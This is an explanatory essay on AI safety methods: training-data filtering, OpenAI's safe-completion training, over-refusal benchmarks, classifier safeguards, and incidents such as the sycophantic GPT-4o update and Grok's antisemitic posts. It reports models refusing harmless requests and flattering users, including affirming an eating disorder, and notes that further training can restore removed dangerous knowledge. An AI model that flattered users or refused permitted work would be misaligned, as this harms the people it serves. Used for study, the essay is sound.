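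How durable filtering looks depends heavily on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents making up 20% of the training text for a model with about a billion parameters. The model needed only 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, about three thousand times fewer than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The gap is probably partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while the biothreat questions require particular facts.

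Glarou and Jaggi also tried something stronger than filtering alone. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Catching up then took 2.1 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone, and the model's general ability suffered little. But 2.1 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

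The closest thing to a full-scale test concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the simulated tasks used for later training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). It still beat Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak". They may not carry over to biology, because hacking draws on the ordinary programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

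### The case for keeping some harmful text

Some researchers think filtering can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%. As it rose, the models produced more toxic text if nothing was done to steer them, but they also became better at telling toxic text from harmless text.

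Including some 4chan text in the training data made toxicity easier to suppress. Li and colleagues found the patterns of internal activity that went with toxic text and steered the model away from them as it wrote. With this steering, models trained on the mixed data produced less toxic output than models trained only on clean text, and lost less of their general ability. The researchers think a model with few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts too. The benefit had a limit, and they don't recommend using as much as 25% 4chan text.

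O'Brien and colleagues don't think this applies to biological threats. Answering a technical question about a virus takes precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, whereas being abusive takes no special knowledge and a model can pick up the tendency from many sources. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

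The distinction is persuasive, but a developer may still want a filtered model to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it, instead of making up an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing individual medical words learned this well, refusing health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' concern, since O'Brien's team and Anthropic both removed whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models as chatbots, so their results can't settle whether the concern is justified.

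### What biology and medicine lose

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly" (an unusually small head in a baby). The strong filter deleted any document that contained at least two listed terms. In a test that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the biothreat documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even at a very cautious setting, the classifier saved from deletion nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged in the final phase.

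General exams may not show the damage from filtering. A model that scores 45% on MMLU has little advanced biology to lose, so we can't learn from the experiment what a vaccine researcher would miss in a much stronger model. Anthropic found that when its researchers made their filters too aggressive, performance on harmless chemistry and biology suffered first.

Deciding what to remove involves several judgements. In *Deep Ignorance*, the makers of WMDP chose the papers, a language model chose the words, and the researchers decided how cautious to be. The researchers acknowledge that they used WMDP as a ready-made target and did not try to define which knowledge is acceptable. At a company, staff make these choices in private. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered its open-weight model's training data with the same filters it used for GPT-4o. But O'Brien and colleagues found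 that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering had given precise details of the method, the amount removed or the effect.

Some secrecy is sensible. O'Brien's team withheld the documents it had removed because they would make a convenient collection for an attacker. A company could still publish which topics it removed, the share of text removed and the test results, so that doctors and biologists could object.

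Another option is to give only some users access to the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, about research with the company AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The researchers instead add a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and train only that group on text about the subject. The developer can later delete the group, or keep it for a vetted laboratory. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting retraining. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

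### Who can use this measure

Only an organisation that pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data. The filter is cheap, but using it on an existing model means training a replacement from scratch. O'Brien's team had a $476,000 computing contract to pretrain models that were neither large nor competitive. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the project, told Fortune that the expense keeps most academic and nonprofit groups from doing such work. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this", she said, "and who knows if they do it".

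A company that builds on someone else's model can ask the supplier what it filtered out and choose a different model if the answer is inadequate. It can also control which search tools and document collections it connects to the model, since these can supply what the filter removed. If it hosts the model itself, it can add classifiers and monitor use. Judging by the Wikipedia test, further training on unrelated documents should leave the protection in place. A biotechnology firm that trains a filtered model further on its own virology papers could unintentionally restore some of the missing knowledge, and would then have to decide who may use the result.

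## How GPT-5 was trained to replace refusals with safe answers

Filtering leaves plenty of risky knowledge in a model, so developers also use post-training to control how it answers. For years OpenAI mainly trained its models to refuse unsafe requests. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company switched to "safe-completions" training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as the company's safety rules allow.

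### How a model learns to refuse

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. If the dangerous prompts in the collection are paired with short apologies, the model learns to apologise when it gets such prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The training software then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In refusal training, a refusal scores high if the rules forbid the request, and an answer scores high if they allow it.

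OpenAI used a more elaborate version, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, two models that reason in writing before they answer. During fine-tuning, a model received each prompt with the relevant safety policy, reasoned about the policy and then answered. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompt and kept the reasoning and answer as a training example. The new model trained on these examples learned to recall the rules without seeing them, but it still chose between complying and refusing.

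That choice works well when someone asks how to make a bomb, but badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, someone who asks which methods car thieves use most may own a car that thieves often target, be writing a crime novel, or be planning to steal a car. The wording is the same in each case. If the model treats the request as malicious, the car owner gets no help. If it treats the request as harmless, refusal training does little to make it withhold any detail.

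Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, showed how fragile the guess can be. They gave o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. Both asked for exactly the same information, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered one in full and refused the other in one line. We can't tell from one pair of prompts how often this happens, but the flaw is easy to see, since any danger lay in the information, which was the same both times.

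### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI began by rewriting its policy on crime and other wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that asked for anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think this suited early models such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, but say newer ones can handle finer distinctions. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance can do that, as can help with troubleshooting, sensitive personal data or ideas for a crime. The model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not practical help with stealing one.

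Intent still matters only when a user says outright that they want to hurt someone. The model should then refuse, even if it would give the same information to anyone else.

The fine-tuning stage worked much as it had for o3, except that the model now learned to choose among three kinds of response:

- It answers in full if the request is harmless.
- It gives general, non-operational guidance if the policy restricts the subject without banning it. This is the safe-completion proper.
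- It declines if it cannot safely help even in part, briefly explains why, and suggests something else.

Another model, with access to the policy, checked the examples and discarded those with unsafe answers.

The larger change came in reinforcement learning. For each response *i*, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer and each give a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two scores:

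*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *s* is the safety score, which is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score is *h*. An answer can earn it by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

Some invented scores for the car question show how this works.

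| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal, with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Broad overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If OpenAI had added the scores instead of multiplying them, the detailed instructions and the bare refusal would have earned almost the same score, 1.0 and 1.1. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and the bare refusal scores low even though it is perfectly safe.

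The last row shows a weakness in the formula. An answer with a small policy violation can score higher than a compliant one if it is sufficiently more helpful, so the formula doesn't strictly rule out small violations. How much this matters depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

### Comparing the two methods

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, one with each method, and aimed to keep everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Both are real products, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so its results can't be attributed entirely to the new safety training.

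The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on subjects such as crime, erotica, hate speech and private data. Each model answered each prompt four times. An AI grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked every answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as before on the others. The model did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every kind of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

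In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Part of the larger gain comes from the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, general safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3. A model that explains its refusals therefore scores higher, even if the explanation is of no use to the person asking.

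The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, an AI grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. We would expect this from a reward that falls as violations become more severe. On the same prompts, the controlled experiment found no difference in how often the answers were safe, but helpfulness rose by about half a point.

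Finally, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written each answer. They relied on their own idea of what was safe because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
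| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled half of this table is the best evidence for the method, because the two models differed only in their safety training and the reviewers were not grading against OpenAI's own rules. However, the reviewers still found the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in three comparisons out of ten, and OpenAI chose the prompts and recruited the reviewers.

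The new method can make the model less helpful to honest users. GPT-5 answered the fireworks question without giving any figures, referred the user to the manufacturer's data and professional safety standards, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. That is far better than a one-line apology, but a licensed professional who wanted the calculation would still have to get it elsewhere, while o3 would have provided it.

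Researchers outside OpenAI have also been moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The aim is to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Later models

OpenAI still trains and tests its models this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model in September, uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure. The test prompts resemble difficult real conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety tests.

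Scores of this kind depend on the grader. When OpenAI looked into a low score for hate speech in its tests of GPT-5.5, it traced the score to requests to translate text with hateful content. Its policies allow such translations, so the test had wrongly counted them as failures.

OpenAI also trained Astra to be more conservative with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18. These limits cover subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. By contrast, the 2025 paper described a single policy for all GPT-5 users.

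GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights OpenAI's admission that its new models had become worse at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. OpenAI compensated by adjusting what the models refuse in high-risk areas. A developer apparently can't assume that a new model will refuse the same requests as the old one.

### Measuring needless refusals

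OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything." Researchers test whether a model refuses too much by giving it harmless requests that look harmful and counting how many it declines.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, apparently because its training had taught it to react to alarming words.

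A few hundred handwritten prompts soon become too easy, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to produce 80,000 for *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and other models checked the results. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

These two tests are now mainly of historical interest. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 categories of sensitive subject and includes a set of test questions that people have checked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that needless refusals persisted across the 29 models they tested. Training models on questions of this kind, paired with carefully reasoned answers, reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall.

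OpenAI now plots the two kinds of error together, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and helps more with legitimate ones than either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. So a more capable model can do better on both, and the trade-off in *OR-Bench* isn't fixed. But for any given model, a developer who makes the rules stricter should still expect more mistaken refusals.

Safe-completions make unhelpful answers harder to count, because a model may avoid refusing and still give an answer too vague to be useful. A simple count of refusals would miss this. A rating scale like the one in the 2025 paper can also pick up partial answers, but it relies more on the grader's judgement. OpenAI says Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats to its answers.

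### Why small error rates matter

Benchmarks consist of tricky prompts, so we can't use them to work out what share of a real service's refusals are mistakes. That share also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the 9,990,000 harmless ones, which sounds like a very low error rate.

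| | 0.5% of harmless requests refused | 0.05% of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Mistaken refusals | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 16% | 66% |
| Harmful requests answered | 500 | 500 |

In the first column, five out of six people who get a refusal have done nothing wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the service catches, and *e* the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then the justified share of refusals is

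*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

Nearly everyone using the service is harmless, so catching every harmful request would raise the figure in the first column only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the error rate tenfold would raise it to 66%.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on the subject. A student who can't get an answer about a virus loses a few minutes, and the company may think that is justified if it stops someone from making a weapon. Preventing a general description of car theft wouldn't justify the same inconvenience.

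### Classifiers around the model

The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers developers put around a model. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 the three leading developers added various stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. Anthropic had its Claude model write many examples of both and used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. The system can therefore let a doubtful request through and block the answer only if it turns out to contain prohibited content. In this respect it resembles safe-completions,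 but it can't improve an answer, only block it.

The classifiers raised the share of real Claude conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype had refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both the refusals of ordinary traffic and the extra computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A check that needs very little computation now screens every conversation using the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. A false alarm in the first check therefore uses a little more computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added only about 1% to the computation required.

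That is the lower error rate in the table above, but the table's 66% doesn't apply to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its requests are harmful. These classifiers also cover a narrow group of subjects, mainly weapons that could kill many people. Harmful requests on those subjects are probably much rarer than one in a thousand, in which case most refusals would still be mistakes, though very few people would experience one.

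A test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release showed why developers want both safety training and classifiers. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, several versions of the model with different safeguards on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when the classifiers were off. With all the safeguards on, every version refused them. Ordinary users and testers with access only to the finished product would not have noticed the gap in the model's training. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The assessment took less than three weeks.

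OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra. In tests with prompts meant to get around the safeguards on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The tests used deliberate attacks, so we can infer little from them about how either model treats an ordinary programmer.

### Who sets the limits

A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks a request. Similar choices come up throughout the system, and different people make them.

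The developer makes the most important choices. Its staff write the policy, decide how heavily the reward model penalises a borderline answer, and choose when to release the trained model. These choices affect every product that uses the model. For example, OpenAI observed in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Instant generally refused fewer requests for mature content than the earlier model. A company that had built a product on the earlier model would have had to check whether the new behaviour suited its customers.

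A deployer can adjust the model for its own setting. A homework app for children might use the system prompt to rule out graphic violence, and add a stricter filter in case the model produces it anyway. Deployers can tighten the limits much more easily than they can loosen them, because developers train their models to keep certain rules regardless of the system prompt. A deployer that runs an open-weight model has more freedom, but has to provide its own classifiers.

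Users can choose among the settings that companies offer. In ChatGPT, parents have some control over how their children use it. Users can also explain the purpose of a request, which often gets a better answer, but the model can't check whether the explanation is true. None of these options lets users see where the company has set the limits or correct a wrong one.

### What the model cannot know

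Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think developers expect too much of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether text is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, which is information the model doesn't have. Their best-known example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into revealing a password. The message may look exactly like an ordinary business email, and the dangerous part is the link or attachment the criminal adds later. A model that refused to write such emails would be useless in an office. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, these include the email provider's filters and the browser's warnings.

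Safe-completions partly answer this argument, because the model doesn't always need to know who is asking. A general explanation of how cars are stolen is useful to a car owner and not much use to a thief, so the model can give it to both. But this works only when some answer helps the legitimate user and not the criminal. With the phishing email, the criminal and the office worker want the same text, and a vaguer email would help neither.

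Some material, though, is harmful whoever asks for it. A generated image of child sexual abuse is unacceptable whatever the user's purpose, so a model can refuse to make one without knowing the context. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for everyday writing and programming, and much weaker for material like this.

The company that runs the model also has information that the model lacks. It can see when a new account requests a thousand polite emails about unpaid invoices, each in the name of a different bank, which is suspicious even though any one of those requests would be unremarkable. OpenAI's "safety context" combines warning signs from several conversations. The company tested GPT-6 Astra with it on exchanges about violence and self-harm in which no single message revealed the user's intentions, and Astra did better than its predecessor. But more context doesn't always improve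 a model's behaviour, and its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

Account history also affects how strict a filter can be. Suppose that 10% of requests from flagged accounts are harmful, instead of 0.1%. A company could then apply a much stricter filter to those accounts, one that wrongly refused 5% of their harmless requests, and 68% of the refusals would still be justified. The same filter would be intolerable for everyone else. This only works if the flags are reasonably accurate. Users flagged by mistake will get worse answers, perhaps without ever finding out why, and should have a way to appeal.

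A product's design can provide context about its users without monitoring individuals. A tool for a hospital's pharmacists can require staff to log in through the hospital, so a question about lethal doses almost certainly comes from someone whose job is to prevent them. The developer doesn't know this unless the hospital puts it in the system prompt.

These replies leave much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point intact, since account records, logins and monitoring all lie outside the model. But they do show that the company running the model, whether the developer or a deployer, can often tell harmful from harmless use better than the model can. To collect the evidence, the company has to keep and examine records of what people ask, including questions some of them wouldn't ask anyone they know.

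## Rolling back a faulty ChatGPT update

Developers keep changing their models after release, and a change meant to improve a model can introduce a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model learns to please the people judging its answers without improving the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. In one case reported by Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder, according to *The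 User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

### How ratings came to reward flattery

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, fresh data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

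One of them added a reward signal, a score that guides reinforcement learning. OpenAI combines several scores, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The new one came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

A simplified formula shows how such a signal can change what a model learns. Let *q* be the score from the existing signals, *u* the score from users' ratings, and *w* the weight the developer gives to the ratings. The reward is

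*R* = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wu*

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The scores below are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.

| Answer | *q* | *u* | Reward if *w* = 0.2 | Reward if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Honest criticism gets a higher reward than flattery as long as *w* is below 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI thinks something like this happened. In what it called an early assessment, the company said that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not blame the ratings alone. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory had also made the flattery worse.

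OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer as soon as they read it. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may press thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later, but the rating will still count in the answer's favour.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users. A sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions and may not realise anything is wrong.

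OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version, a method called A/B testing. These users seemed to like the update. But its A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved.

Expert testers also talked to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled these doubts. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called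 "the wrong call".

OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but did not require anyone to check for it before release. People at the company had been discussing the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. So the doubt about whether designers can foresee misuse is little excuse here.

### Five days in April

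OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished by Friday. It watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

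The prompt edit gave the faulty model new instructions but did not change its weights, which still carried the tendency it had learned in training. OpenAI said the edit removed "much of" the harm. The rollback replaced the weights, which also undid any real improvements in the update. OpenAI could roll back the update only because it still had the old model and ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything.

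### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. It planned to offer a choice of personalities.

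There is good evidence for some of this. The safety document for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes a sycophancy test. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores to train the model. In early measurements of real conversations, it found sycophantic answers 69% less often among free users and 75% less often among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. The company introduced selectable personalities at the same time. Training on sycophancy scores still carries some of the old risk, because a model can learn to score well without becoming more honest.

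The promise to block launches is harder for outsiders to check. If OpenAI holds back an update because testers dislike how it behaves, the public will probably never hear about it.

GPT-4o itself remained in use for a long time. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them protested. OpenAI finally removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time it was also a central subject of lawsuits over users' suicides. Other companies could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets their software send requests to the model. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when GPT-4o leaves the API.

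Some users still want GPT-4o back. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes supporters filling an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain that newer models had become stupider. One praised GPT-4o for understanding people in real time. These users may value more than flattery, but their attachment complicates OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, since people can stay satisfied for years with a product that isn't good for them.

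### The kinds of patch

A company can repair a fault in several ways. The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that runs the model itself.

| Patch | Speed | Reach | Risk of new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Conversations in products that use that prompt | High if nobody tests the edit, because one line can affect every subject |
| Change a filter | Hours to adjust, often weeks to build | Everything that passes through the filter | Mistaken refusals |
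| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone using the hosted version | Low, but old faults return and improvements disappear |
| Train further | Days to weeks | Every product that adopts the new version | Behaviour may change on unrelated subjects |
| Retire the model | Usually months | Everyone using the company's servers | Products may behave differently with the replacement |

The right measure depends on the fault. A filter can catch pictures or instructions that are dangerous in themselves, but it would have done little to stop the flattery. "That's a great idea" is a good answer when the idea is great, so a filter would have to judge the idea as well as the answer, which is nearly as hard as giving good advice.

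A company can roll back a model only if an earlier version doesn't have the fault. Rolling back GPT-4o was easy because the fault was new. If a model has had a fault since its first release, the company has to train it further or replace it.

Further training can have unexpected side effects. Bengio and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI largely restored the good behaviour of a model with this problem by training it further on a few hundred harmless examples.

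Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried to patch sycophancy more directly in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They prompted a model to give sycophantic and honest answers to the same questions, recorded its internal activity each time, and took the average difference between the two. This difference, the persona vector, is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to sycophancy. They then trained the models on data that made them more sycophantic, and tried two repairs.

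The simpler repair subtracts the vector from the model's activity while it writes. This reduced the sycophancy, but strong corrections also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The other repair adds the vector during training and stops adding it afterward. Because the vector already produces the sycophancy during training, the training data no longer pushes the weights to produce it. This method limited the unwanted change with much less damage to general ability.

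The developer therefore has to start using the better method before the fault appears, and has to know which trait to look for. OpenAI could have used a similar method in April 2025 only if it had already been measuring sycophancy during training. It would still have needed the cruder repairs for a fault that nobody expected.

### When the prompt is the fault

Prompt edits are fast partly because they can skip the tests that a new model goes through. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic material. xAI turned off the replies on 8 July and apologised four days later. It said an update to the software around the model, active for 16 hours, had caused the problem by adding old instructions to the system.

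xAI tested the instructions one by one to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging, like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The company removed them, rebuilt that part of the system and published the new prompt.

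OpenAI and xAI had each made changes that caused a chatbot to go along with users too readily. At OpenAI, the behavior came from the model's weights, so editing the prompt was only a temporary fix. If xAI's explanation is right, deleting the instructions removed the immediate cause.

xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but this lets the model off too lightly. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation doesn't ask for praise of Hitler, and a model with stronger safety training could have followed it without giving any. The company had also had a warning. In May 2025, after an unauthorised prompt change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised stricter checks on such changes. Two months later, a different route into the system produced something worse. (The image restrictions that xAI added to Grok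 in January 2026 were another repair after public outrage.)

A developer could reduce this risk by running the same behaviour tests on a new prompt as on a new model, and releasing it to a small group first. In an emergency, there may be time for only a short version of these checks. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit was a reasonable risk because the model was already misbehaving and a rollback was hours away.

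### Products that the patch misses

Many people use a model through another company's product. When OpenAI edits ChatGPT's system prompt, the edit doesn't affect a homework app that uses the same model through the API, because the app has its own prompt. App makers can choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. This protects them from a bad update, but they don't get repairs until they switch versions.

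Retiring a model also removes it from these products, though not always smoothly. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that the shutdown would include versions that customers had trained further for their own use. A website owner may not know which model a plugin depends on.

A test of election information shows how hard it can be to tell which version of a product has a fault. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test before the November 2026 US midterms. It covered seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had collected 151,872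 answers by late October.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In three states, the testers also asked some questions in Spanish. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

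The testers may have reached some services through a developer interface, which can lack the safeguards of the consumer product. This could help explain the differences between services, but Gardner does not specify which interface the testers used.

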